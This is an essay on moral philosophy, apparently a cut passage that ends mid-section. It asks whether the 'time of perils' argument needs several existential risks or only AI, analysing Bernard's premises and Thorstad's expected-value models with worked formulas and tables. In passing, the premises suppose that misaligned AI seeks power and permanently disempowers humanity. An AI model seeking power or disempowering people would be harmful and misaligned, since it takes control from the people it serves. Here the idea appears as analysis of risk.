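# Whether the time of perils argument needs several existential risks or can rest on AI alone

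## The argument, the question and the terms

Defenders of the time of perils argument in moral philosophy hold that the risk of humanity destroying itself is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next stretch of history. They conclude that reducing the risk now is exceptionally valuable for humanity's whole future. Some of them are concerned with many dangers, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Others focus almost entirely on AI. They see an AI that pursues the wrong aims as the threat, and one that pursues the right aims as the way to safety.

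The question is whether the present would still be a critical period if AI were the only serious existential risk. Someone may fear AI but think that enough people would survive any nuclear war or pandemic to rebuild. That view weakens the argument if it needs several serious risks, but may strengthen it if AI alone is enough, because fewer dangers would have to end before humanity was safe.

### The terms

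In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Many terrible events would not meet this definition. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would turn into a nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10 and 50 percent, but he warns against reading this as the chance that humanity would have ended, since it is far from certain that such a war would have destroyed the species or its civilisation.

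An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and this is the sense the argument needs. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, which is instead about "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, an existential catastrophe either kills off such life prematurely or does drastic, lasting damage to its chances of developing in a desirable way. The two definitions give much the same result for a pandemic, but they may not for AI. Machines that killed everyone and survived would themselves be intelligent life that began on Earth, so on Bostrom's definition one would still have to show that they had ruined the prospects for a desirable future.

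Aligned AI is advanced AI that reliably does what it should, which can mean either what its legitimate overseers intend or what it really ought to do. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) describes how the two could conflict. An AI that followed human intentions could in theory create unhappy digital minds as slaves, if that were the best way to produce what people wanted.

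The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives this period. In Thorstad's version, the perilous period lasts several centuries. The *Time of perils* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the help of evidence), says only that humanity is living through a time of unusually high risk. The word "unusually" only implies the later fall, but most of the difficulty concerns that fall. Risk has to fall far, and it has to stay low, because three centuries of calm followed by a new danger would not give humanity a long future.

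### Where the idea comes from

The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a pattern that might repeat on many planets, in which intelligent creatures discover science, find that it can save and take lives on an enormous scale, and then either limit its use and "safely pass through the time of perils" or perish. The six human-made dangers he listed for the Earth were global warming, the chemicals that attack the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, technology for moving asteroids, biological weapons and the mass extinction of other species. He did not list AI, though he thought that other dangers, perhaps more serious ones, had probably yet to be discovered. To protect the species, he proposed self-sufficient settlements on many worlds, because a disaster on one would probably not affect the others.

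MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects three passages in which the moral philosopher Derek Parfit made the same sort of claim. In 1984 Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and added that if humanity acted wisely, it would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he said that many things might end human history soon, that a really large asteroid was the simplest example, and that nuclear war was probably not one of them. MacAskill points out that Parfit's written work gives no argument for the claim.

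Ord gives much more of an argument. He dates the period from the first atomic bomb, when the threat from human action overtook the threat from nature, and he attributes the danger to humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom. Climate change, engineered pathogens and AI have since added to the risk from nuclear weapons. He thinks humanity could not survive many centuries at the present level of risk, so the period must end within a few centuries, either because people reduce the risk or because they destroy themselves. This reasoning doesn't establish how likely people are to reduce the risk, although Ord is hopeful. His later lecture, *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024), still covers four serious risks, including AI.

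All three men had several dangers in mind when they wrote these works. But versions of the argument based on a single danger are older than the AI-centred one. During the Cold War, that danger was nuclear war. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) presented the choice as one between ending the human race and renouncing war. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) argued that extinction by nuclear arms would be, in a sense, an even greater loss than the death of everyone alive, because it would prevent all future generations from existing. According to Ord, nuclear war was so dominant a risk that the whole discussion of existential risk was framed around it, and that discussion faded when the Cold War ended.

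Sagan himself had once argued in this way. In a *Foreign Affairs* article about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, Sagan (1983) estimated how many people extinction would prevent from living. He assumed a steady population, lifetimes of about 100 years and a span of ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. This gave some 500 trillion people, which made extinction, by this measure, about a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

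The Cold War texts therefore rest the case for very high stakes on one danger. They offer less support for the other half of the hypothesis, that safety would last. Sagan's calculation holds only if humanity survives for about ten million years after escaping nuclear war, which corresponds to an average risk from everything else of about one in 100,000 per century. He based this on the lifespan of successful species, which is evidence about natural dangers but hardly any evidence about weapons not yet invented. Eleven years later, his own list of dangers had six entries. Anyone who now replaces nuclear war with AI in the argument has to explain why the list won't grow again.

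Defenders of the AI-centred version can draw on a different tradition to explain why safety would last. MacAskill distinguishes the time of perils view from what he calls the Value Lock-In view, which he associates above all with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On that view, a coming technology, most probably AI more intelligent than humans, will let the agents who control it preserve their values indefinitely and so settle the rest of history. This need not involve extinction. The AI-centred time of perils argument combines the two views by treating misaligned AI as the peril and the enduring influence of aligned AI as the reason safety lasts. Bernard draws on work about AI and lock-in when he discusses how risk could fall and stay low. The argument therefore does not need Sagan's settlements in space or Ord's growth in wisdom to keep risk low, though either might help.

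### Three conclusions

People often run together three conclusions:

- Risk is high now and will be low later.
- Our time is therefore unusually important.
- Lowering risk now has astronomical value.

Each claim requires more than the one before. The claim that risk is high now and will be low later is only a forecast, and involves no ethical judgment or opinion about what anyone can do.

The importance of our time depends on what people can do. Suppose a cloud of debris will cross the Earth's orbit this century with a one in five chance of killing everyone, no one can deflect it, and nothing like it will ever come again. Risk would be high now and low later, but there would be no special reason to act now. MacAskill makes the general point that without some unusual opportunity to reduce the risk, the time of perils view would be of historical interest only. He adds that a later period might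 be even more dangerous, and so could matter more than ours. He therefore measures the importance of a time by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it for others to spend later.

MacAskill doubts that the present stands out by that measure. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential of them is one in a million trillion before looking at any evidence. Informal arguments about AI or nuclear weapons seem to him far too weak to overcome those odds. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill builds a vast future into the claim, whereas Parfit's hinge of history is a time when survival is in real doubt. Mogensen argues that we should average the odds over possible futures instead of taking the odds for an average future. If there is a 10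 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the starting probability is then at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher.

Mogensen's correction is sound as a reading of Parfit, but the second conclusion is still hard to reach. Ten percent of one in 7,700 is one in 77,000, and nearly all of that probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, where being among the most influential people still to live is not remarkable. A claim that our time is a turning point within a long future still needs strong evidence of its own. Versions that rely on lock-in may need it most, because in them a few decades or a century determine almost everything that matters for the future.

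The third conclusion is what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of lowering existential risk today have astronomical value. Here the size of the later fall matters a great deal. Suppose that risk stands at 20 percent this century and drops to 1 percent in every century after. The present would be by far the most dangerous time, and quite possibly the best one in which to act. But at 1 percent a century humanity could expect only about a hundred further centuries, which is a long time and nowhere near an astronomical one. To get to astronomical value one has to add that post-peril risk is tiny, that the long future is good, that present efforts really do move the risk, and that morality gives great weight to people who do not yet exist. Thorstad's challenge, in brief, is that a high estimate of present risk makes the thesis harder to defend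 unless risk later falls very far. (In principle someone could reach the thesis by another road, without thinking our own time special. The time of perils argument goes by way of the fall.)

### The exchange of October 2023

Bernard posted his report on the EA Forum on 24 October 2023. It lists 18 premises that a strong, AI-centred version of the argument might need. One is that risks other than AI are "non-negligible" but do not guarantee extinction before aligned AI arrives. A commenter, Michael St. Jules, asked whether the argument works even if the other risks are negligible, provided that AI risk is not. He thought the premise should say only that other risks do not guarantee extinction before aligned AI arrives. Bernard agreed that one can reach the time of perils conclusion with AI as the only existential risk. He said he had included the other risks because he was describing a view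 that seemed popular among people who work on the subject, and they worry about other risks too.

The next day Michael Plant, another commenter, remarked that 18 premises is a lot for a philosophical argument. Bernard answered that four broad claims would be enough: high risk now, much lower risk later, a long future of positive value, and a moral framework that gives this future a lot of weight. He thought the slimmed-down argument focuses on AI alone, because AI bears on the first three claims. He was least sure about the fall in risk. He was especially unsure whether AI would be capable enough to reduce the other risks and prevent misaligned AI, and whether it would stay aligned almost indefinitely. If AI is the only risk, it no longer has to reduce the others, but the doubts about preventing misaligned AI and staying aligned remain.

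St. Jules was plainly right about the forecast. If AI is the only source of existential risk and that source disappears, total risk falls from high to near zero. A second source would only add another danger for humanity to survive. But "the time of perils conclusion" could mean any of the three conclusions, and Bernard's report concerns the most demanding one, that lowering risk is overwhelmingly valuable. A few lines in a comment thread are not enough to settle whether AI alone supports that conclusion too.

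Settling the question requires writing out the premises that remain when AI is the only serious risk, then calculating how the value of lowering AI risk depends on them, with one risk and with several. The calculation also requires knowing how many serious risks there are, whether AI risk ends once aligned systems exist, and what could end the other risks. Since none of these facts is certain, the next step is to ask how much of the conclusion still holds when the premises are in doubt. The practical question is then whether the answer changes any decision about building advanced AI, delaying it or doing without it.

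## Which premises the argument needs if AI is the only serious risk

To see what the argument needs when AI is the only serious risk, one can take Bernard's 18 premises, strike out every other risk and check what is left. Rethink Priorities groups the premises under four broad claims:

| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now, and people can lower it | 1–5: Developers become able to build AI that plans and acts strategically; they have strong incentives to deploy it; aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned AI seeks power; some of it permanently disempowers humanity. 6: Other risks are non-negligible but don't guarantee extinction before aligned AI arrives. |
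| Aligned AI brings risk down to a lasting low level | 7: Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks. 8: It also eliminates the risk of misaligned AI. 9: It stays aligned indefinitely. 10: No bad actor ever controls an AI that simply follows intentions. 11: There are no unknown unknowns. |
| The future will be very large and good | 12–16: Aligned AI produces a lot of value; human lives are good; animal lives are not too bad; digital minds matter and fare tolerably; humanity meets no aliens. |
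| Morality gives this future overwhelming weight | 17–18: The value of many lives adds up; future lives count for nearly as much as present ones. |

The number of risks matters mainly to premises 6 to 11. Premises 1 to 5, which Bernard takes from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, concern AI alone. Premises 12 to 18 change little if AI is the only serious risk, though premise 16 is slightly affected because hostile aliens would be another risk. However many risks there are, none of the 18 premises supports the part of the first claim that says people can lower the risk.

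### What advocates believe and what the argument needs

Bernard calls the premises placeholders. He says that they do not form a logical argument and that a reasonable person could think some of them unnecessary. A premise can be on a list like this because advocates believe it or because the conclusion does not follow without it. Bernard conceded to St. Jules that premise 6 includes the other risks because advocates worry about them. One can test whether the argument needs a premise by supposing that it is false, keeping everything else, and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

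Some people do hold the view Bernard describes. Rethink Priorities quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who expects the future to be "short and grim" if humanity never gets AI, most likely because people will kill themselves with synthetic biology. It also quotes Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk and thinks that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI "and many other things". Both have more than one danger in mind, and Alexander's remark depends on there being more than one. But these quotations only show what two advocates think. Someone could reject everything Alexander believes about synthetic biology and still expect AI to endanger humanity for a while and then become safe.

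### Striking out the other risks

The first half of premise 6, that other risks are non-negligible, is one of these descriptions. Bernard suggests that the case would come into question if the other risks were much higher or much lower than Ord estimates. He is right about higher risks, which might kill everyone first, but it is harder to see why lower ones would be a problem. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at about 10 percent from unaligned AI, about 3 percent each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, and one in six in total. If AI were the only real risk, the total would still be about 10 percent, which is high by any ordinary standard.

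The other risks make the claim that risk is high now somewhat more secure. If alignment turned out to be easy, the one-risk version would no longer have a perilous period. On Ord's figures, the several-risk version would still have a risk of nearly 7 percent from other sources, and aligned AI might still be what reduces it.

The second half of premise 6, that the other risks do not guarantee extinction before aligned AI arrives, becomes trivial. Bernard's example is a period before transformative AI in which biological weapons get far ahead of the defences against them. If no such weapon could end humanity, then none will do so while people are waiting for aligned AI. (Even in the several-risk version the wording is too weak. A 99 percent chance of dying in a pandemic first is not a guarantee, but it would cut the expected payoff from aligned AI to a hundredth. The several-risk version really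 needs good odds of getting that far.)

If AI is the only serious risk, the argument no longer needs Premise 7, that aligned AI could solve the other risks. This removes many difficulties, because Bernard doubts that premise on several grounds. Aligned AI might be unable to prevent a supervolcano or a gamma-ray burst. Wars between great powers might be even harder to prevent, and AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Stopping every biological attack might take more surveillance than people would accept. Developers might also have to make their systems less capable to keep them aligned, which would make those systems worse at dealing with the other risks. With only AI risk to address, a fairly modest AI would be enough, as long as it could hold off misaligned rivals whose developers had not limited their capabilities.

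The argument still needs that condition, which is premise 8, along with premises 9 and 10, because all three are about AI itself. Building one aligned system does not stop someone else from building a misaligned one. The aligned system, or the people using it, must be able to counter whatever comes later, and Bernard asks what freedoms people might have to give up for this protection. The system must also stay aligned despite outsiders' attempts to corrupt it and possible drift in its aims from one version to the next. A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thought that only an exceptionally well aligned AI could do this. An AI that does not kill everyone immediately might still fail to keep good values for several million years, or to coordinate with AIs in space colonies that have different values.

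How strong premise 10 is depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI is one that does what it ought to do, it would refuse to help a terrorist, and the premise needs almost no further argument. But an AI that is aligned in the sense of doing what its overseers intend would help whoever had taken control of it. Bernard, summarising the popular view, writes that aligned AI is by definition no threat to humanity, but this is true only in the first sense.

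Misuse of AI can also bring back a risk that the one-risk version was meant to exclude. Suppose someone does not count pandemics as a serious existential risk because nobody knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. Then a group gets hold of an obedient AI and orders it to design one. If this counts as AI risk, ending AI risk includes preventing such pandemics, which is much of what premise 7 required.

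Premise 11 becomes harder to satisfy. As Bernard explains it, the premise requires that people, or at least their AI systems, be aware of every existential risk and have a strategy for each before it wipes humanity out. The premise can therefore hold even if nobody today has thought of some danger, as long as a capable AI will find it and deal with it in time. The one-risk version cannot rely on this because it drops premise 7. It requires that AI be the only serious existential risk and that nothing else ever become one, including technologies that nobody has yet imagined. Another commenter on Thorstad's post described a similar position, on which existential risk consists of a small number of separate hazards, so solving one could remove much of the total. The commenter strongly disagreed with this position, partly because it requires immense confidence that no larger hazard will come along.

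There is a general reason to doubt that AI is the last dangerous technology. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad observes that people who think existential risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be far more powerful than ours, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Someone who thinks only AI is an existential threat can partly answer this by pointing to the long series of powerful inventions that never threatened the species. That answer is weaker for someone who believes nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI have all become existential threats, because three examples naturally lead them to expect a fourth. So the one-risk version makes a stronger claim about the future, but the people who hold it may also have more reason to believe that claim.

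Calling AI the only "serious" risk can also mislead, because much smaller risks can still limit how long humanity is likely to survive. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at one in a thousand from climate change and one in 10,000 from all natural causes, compared with 10 percent from AI. But in the simplest model Thorstad considers, where risk is the same in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about 100,000 more years at a risk of one in a thousand. At one in 10,000 it can expect about a million years, a tenth of the time Sagan assumed. The one-risk version therefore needs all the other risks combined to be small enough, for long enough, to allow an astronomically long future, not just small compared with AI risk today.

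### The time after aligned AI arrives

St. Jules's shorter premise 6, which keeps only the second half of the original, corrects the list in *Charting the precipice*. However, it does not include all the assumptions the argument needs about the other risks, because it covers only the time before aligned AI arrives.

Suppose engineered pandemics carry a constant existential risk of 3 percent per century, and aligned AI arrives in fifty years and ends AI risk for good. Humanity then has a better than 98 percent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics until then, so St. Jules's premise is true. But if the AI can do nothing about pandemics, the 3 percent risk continues in every later century, and humanity can expect to last only about 32 centuries more.

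Premise 7 in Bernard's list rules this out, since it requires aligned AI to solve the other risks. St. Jules did not propose removing that premise, so his wording is enough. If there are no other serious risks, premise 7 is true because there is nothing to solve, so St. Jules was right that the argument does not need other serious risks. Someone who believes there are other serious risks but drops premise 7 needs another reason to think those risks will end.

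The same point is easy to put in symbols. Let *a* be the AI risk per century that remains after the perilous period, and *n* the background risk, which comes from everything else. When both are small, post-peril risk is roughly their sum:

*r_l* ≈ *a* + *n*

If the two risks are independent, the exact combined risk is *a* + *n* − *an*, because adding *a* and *n* counts twice the cases in which both catastrophes would occur. Premises 8 to 10 are meant to keep *a* close to zero, but they don't reduce *n*.

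### Four versions of the argument

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The conclusion of the time of perils argument is that existential risk will fall to a low level and stay there. Each version of the argument assumes that aligned AI ends the risk from AI.

| Version | Other serious risks | What ends them | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
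| A | None, now or later | Nothing has to | Yes |
| B | Several | Aligned AI | Yes |
| C | Several | Nothing; aligned AI ends only AI risk | No |
| D | Several | Something other than AI | Yes |

Version C fails because *n* stays the same however well alignment goes. In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Matthew Rendall defends longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, against Thorstad. But he agrees with Thorstad that it is not enough to end some existential risks while others persist, or to suppress them only for a while. If Ord's 3 percent risk from pandemics and 3 percent risk from unforeseen dangers applied to every later century, humanity could expect only about 16 more centuries after AI became perfectly safe.

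People can adopt version C without noticing. They argue that AI is by far the largest risk and that solving alignment would end that risk, and they conclude that humanity would then be safe. This follows only if AI is the only serious risk or if something else deals with the other risks. In version C, work on AI could still be very valuable because it would remove the largest risk, but it would not have astronomical value on these grounds.

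Version B depends on premise 7 in full. Rendall suggests that a benign superintelligence with no rivals might neutralise the other existential risks, and that this is not wildly unlikely even if the odds are against it. Thorstad mentions a similar idea in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, where a single entity gains control of civilisation and manages existential risks, but sets it aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. A commenter on his forum post argued that any AI that could wipe out humans on other planets would also be able to reduce existential risk sharply if it were aligned.

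This gives version B some support, since a system like that would be very powerful. But a protector fails if even one attack succeeds, and an aligned AI might also have to respect rights and freedoms that a misaligned one would ignore. An AI's power to destroy humanity everywhere is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an aligned AI could keep humanity safe everywhere.

In version D, AI risk ends and something else deals with the other risks. Another commenter on Thorstad's post described one way this could happen. The commenter argued that AI is a one-off danger because the first superhuman AI will either wipe humanity out or not, and if it doesn't, later AIs will face a rival of similar intelligence with a head start. Space settlements would give little protection against such an AI, but once that danger had passed, they would remove a much larger share of the remaining risk, even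 if the AI had not permanently solved humanity's other problems.

Shulman's own reasons for expecting risk to fall combine versions B and D. The *Time of perils* entry on the EA Forum reproduces a comment from 2022 in which he listed seven. Five of them do not mention AI:

- wealth and technology that protect people from natural disasters
- cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation against biological threats
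- technology that shields neutral countries from nuclear winter
- local production, which makes supply chains easier to rebuild
- space colonies that survive a disaster elsewhere

The sixth is aligned AI, and the seventh is that advanced technology makes stable policies possible. For example, AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. These versions can be combined, since AI might end one danger and better medical technology another.

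Version D has a problem with timing. The perilous period lasts until the last serious risk has ended. In version A that happens when AI is safe, and in version B when aligned AI has dealt with the other risks. In version D it could happen centuries later, if the other risks end only once there are large settlements in space. Risk would still fall eventually, so the argument is valid as a forecast. But Thorstad shows that the value of reducing today's risk falls quickly as the perilous period gets longer. To support astronomical value, version D therefore needs the further premise that the other risks will end soon.

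Versions A, B and D all imply that every serious risk apart from AI, present or future, either ends permanently or never exists. This is all the argument needs to assume about the other risks, and it is weaker than any of the three versions. Someone can accept it without deciding whether pandemics are an existential risk, or whether AI or medicine would stop them if they were.

### Where the list is weakest

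When Plant asked which of the 18 premises were the least plausible, Bernard replied in the comments on *Charting the precipice* that "no unknown unknowns" (premise 11) seemed the least plausible of those about falling risk, though its nature made it hard to know what to do with it. This counts against version A, which drops premise 7 but needs a stronger form of premise 11.

Version A also gains less from dropping premise 7 than it would if the premises were independent. Bernard notes that many of them are probably correlated: if AI can solve the other existential risks, it is also more likely to be able to prevent misaligned AI. Conversely, someone who already expects aligned AI to be powerful enough to stop every misaligned rival, as all four versions require, has some reason to expect it to handle pandemics as well. That person needs to assume little more to accept version B, which also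 allows for unforeseen dangers. Version A makes more sense for someone who doubts that AI could protect humanity from everything but has separate reasons to think that nothing except AI could destroy humanity.

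## Calculating the value of lowering AI risk with one risk and with several

Versions A and B are both valid arguments that existential risk will become low and stay low, but neither shows how valuable it is to lower AI risk now. That value depends on whether AI is the only serious existential risk and, if it isn't, on whether the other risks end. Most of the algebra for calculating it comes from Thorstad's models. These treat existential risk as a single quantity, so the last step is to separate out the risk from AI.

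### Constant risk

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad starts from a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, after which there is no more value. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, a chance of (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one as well, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is the sum:

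*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risk as it was. If *r* is 20 percent and *f* is a tenth, this century's risk falls from 20 to 18 percent. In general the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The value of the cut is therefore:

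*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out, so halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent does exactly as much good as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. Even eliminating the risk for the century is worth only one extra century.

*The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018, also circulated under the name Adamczewski) reports Ord's explanation of this. A high risk per century leaves little future to save, while a low risk leaves a long future but lets people make only a small absolute change in the chance of reaching it. The two effects cancel exactly. Half a century of expected survival is still a great deal, but Ord thinks it is in keeping with the difficulty of halving the risk, which might require people to give up new technologies or live under much heavier surveillance.

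Thorstad looks for a way to avoid this result while keeping risk constant, and doesn't find one. If people remove a fixed number of percentage points rather than a fixed fraction of the risk, each point is worth more when risk is low. One point is worth a twentieth of a century when risk is 20 percent per century, and half a century when it is 2 percent. Someone who thinks existential risk is very high then has less reason to reduce it than an optimist does. Cutting risk by a tenth in every future century, which is far more than most institutions could hope to do, is worth five-ninths of a century when risk is 20 percent. At that level of risk, even a 90 percent cut in every century is worth only 45 centuries.

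### A perilous period that ends

The result changes if risk falls. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad lets the risk be *r* for *N* centuries and *r_l* in every century after that. A future that begins when the perilous period ends has the same form as before, with the lower risk in it:

*V_SAFE* = *v*(1 − *r_l*)/*r_l*

A cut of *f* in this century's risk still raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. But the survivors now have two things to look forward to: the rest of the perilous period, and then, with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹, the safe future. Adding the two gives Thorstad's formula for the value of the cut:

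*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ *V_SAFE*

The first term can never exceed *fv*, so any case for astronomical value has to come from the second. Thorstad works out the formula for a risk of 20 percent during the perilous period and a cut of one tenth this century. Some of the results are:

| Post-peril risk per century | Perilous period of 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
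| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

(The running text of Thorstad's draft attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent. The formula gives 16 there.)

Lowering AI risk has high value only if the perilous period is short. At a 20 percent risk per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries, an 11 percent chance of surviving ten, and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend, since a long life probably follows. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

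Risk after the time of perils must also be very low. At 1 percent per century, humanity could expect to survive only about a hundred more centuries on average, and a much longer future would require far lower risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that humanity would need a risk below about two in a million per century to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years.

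When both conditions hold, the effect is large. In Sittler's example, the risk is 10 percent per century and drops to 0.1 percent after a thousand years. Halving this century's risk adds 19.5 centuries to humanity's expected future, 39 times what it would add if the risk never dropped.

Thorstad's general theme is that pessimism about present risk lowers the value of reducing it. In this model that holds only when the perilous period is long. The second term contains *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹, which rises with *r* until *r* reaches 1/*N* and falls after that. Take a post-peril risk of 0.01 percent. With ten perilous centuries, raising the estimate of present risk from 20 to 40 percent cuts the value from about 27*v* to about 4*v*, because humanity is then so unlikely to get through the remaining nine. With two perilous centuries, the same change raises the value from 160*v* to 240*v*. And if the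 perilous period is this century alone, the whole formula shrinks to:

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r_l*

In that case, a higher present risk always makes a proportional cut more valuable. The first condition is also met automatically, since no perilous period that has already begun could be much shorter. This case matters most for AI, because many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come and go within a century.

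### Splitting the risk by source

Thorstad's formula cannot show how the other risks affect the value of work on AI, because *r* and *r_l* each combine all the risks. The calculation below separates them. It uses the parts of Thorstad's model, but its formula and results do not appear in Thorstad's papers.

Assume that AI is what writers on the subject call a transition risk, a risk that humanity runs once while passing through a change. It comes this century, with probability *a*, and doesn't return. All other sources together carry a risk of *n* this century. From next century on, the risk from every source is *r_l*. If the two risks are independent, humanity survives the century with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*), and cutting AI risk by a fraction *f* raises that by *fa*(1 − *n*). Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *V_SAFE* for the rest, which comes to *v*/*r_l*. So the cut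 is worth:

*f* × *a* × (1 − *n*) × *v*/*r_l*

The other risks appear in this formula in two places. Their level this century affects 1 − *n*, the chance that nothing else destroys humanity first. Whatever remains of them afterwards is part of *r_l*, which divides the whole value of the future.

This example uses Ord's estimates of existential risk, which are 10 percent from AI and one in six in total. If the risks are independent, the other sources together carry a risk of about 7.4 percent, because 0.9 × 0.926 is about five-sixths. Simple subtraction gives 6.7 percent because it leaves out the overlap. The example again cuts AI risk by a tenth, from 10 to 9 percent.

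| Version | Other risk this century (*n*) | Post-peril risk (*r_l*) | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI is the only serious risk | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100*v* |
| B: aligned AI ends the other risks | 0.074 | 0.0001 | 93*v* |
| B, but aligned AI removes only 90% of the other risk | 0.074 | 0.0074 | 1.25*v* |
| C: aligned AI ends only AI risk | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.125*v* |

The value in Version B is 7 percent lower than in Version A because there is a 7 percent chance that a pandemic, a war or something else ends humanity this century, in which case the work on AI was wasted. Having other serious risks now doesn't lower the value any further, as long as those risks end. So the argument doesn't need them, even to support astronomical value.

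The value falls by a factor of 740 between B and C. Both have the same risks this century and the same cut in AI risk. The only difference is that in C the 7.4 percent risk recurs every century, which leaves humanity with an expected future of about a dozen centuries after this one. Cutting AI risk by a tenth is then worth about twelve years, even if AI alignment succeeds completely and permanently.

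The third row is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes that aligned AI will take care of the other risks. Even if an AI system removed nine-tenths of the risk from pandemics, nuclear war and all the unknown dangers, the cut in AI risk would be worth only one and a quarter centuries. To bring the other risks down from 7.4 percent to the 0.01 percent in version B, the system would have to remove nearly 99.9 percent of them.

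The figure of 100*v* depends on setting *r_l* to 0.0001, the lowest value in Thorstad's table. A commenter on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero* thought that risk in a stable future would be nearer one in a million per century, apart from a few exotic possibilities. That would give 10,000*v* for version A and about 9,300*v* for version B, but it would not raise the value for version C. The gap between A and B stays at 7 percent as long as both use the same *r_l*. But someone might have better grounds for a low *r_l* in one version than in the other, and that could easily matter more than the 7 percent gap.

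In version D the other risks end too, but later and for reasons unconnected with AI. Suppose they stay at 7.4 percent for some centuries after the AI transition and then drop to 0.01 percent. The cut in AI risk is worth 63*v* if they last five centuries, 43*v* if they last ten and 20*v* if they last twenty. These figures fall more slowly than Thorstad's because the risk that remains once AI risk is gone is well under half of 20 percent. Version D therefore needs the other risks to end within some centuries, but they can last a good deal longer than Thorstad's table suggests.

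*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, another extension of the Ord and Adamczewski model, which Muñoz Morán wrote for Rethink Priorities, reaches a similar result about dangers that pass. It compares a single perilous period with two that are separated by a stretch of low risk. The second period lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about a quarter, according to the summary of the results, and by rather less in most of the tabulated figures. A later danger that ends takes away the share of futures in which it kills everyone, but it doesn't shorten the futures in which humanity survives it.

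But these losses compound if there are many transition risks. Sittler considers the possibility that humanity has to discover hundreds of separately dangerous technologies before it has found them all. With 500 of them and a 1 percent risk from each, humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving them all. Each would be a transition risk that never returned, but together they would destroy more than 99 percent of the value. The loss in version B is small only if few such dangers are still to come.

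The formula is proportional to *a*, the level of AI risk, so if the risk were 20 percent instead of 10, cutting it by a tenth would be worth 200*v* in version A. Removing one percentage point is worth 100*v* whether AI risk is 20 percent or 2. Pessimism about AI therefore never lowers the value of reducing AI risk in this model, whereas in the constant-risk model it made each percentage point worth less.

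Other risks can also make work on existential risk as a whole more valuable. In version B, cutting the total risk of one in six by a tenth is worth 167*v*, compared with 100*v* in version A, because there is more danger to remove. The 7 percent loss applies only to work on AI. Version C has different implications for where effort should go. A lasting 10 percent cut in the other risks would be worth 1.35*v*, more than ten times as much as the same proportional cut in AI risk, although AI is the larger danger this century.

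### Background risk

Version C contains a mistake that Thorstad calls ignoring background risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that published estimates of the benefit of reducing one risk tend to leave out the other risks that the people saved will still face. The main example comes from biosecurity.

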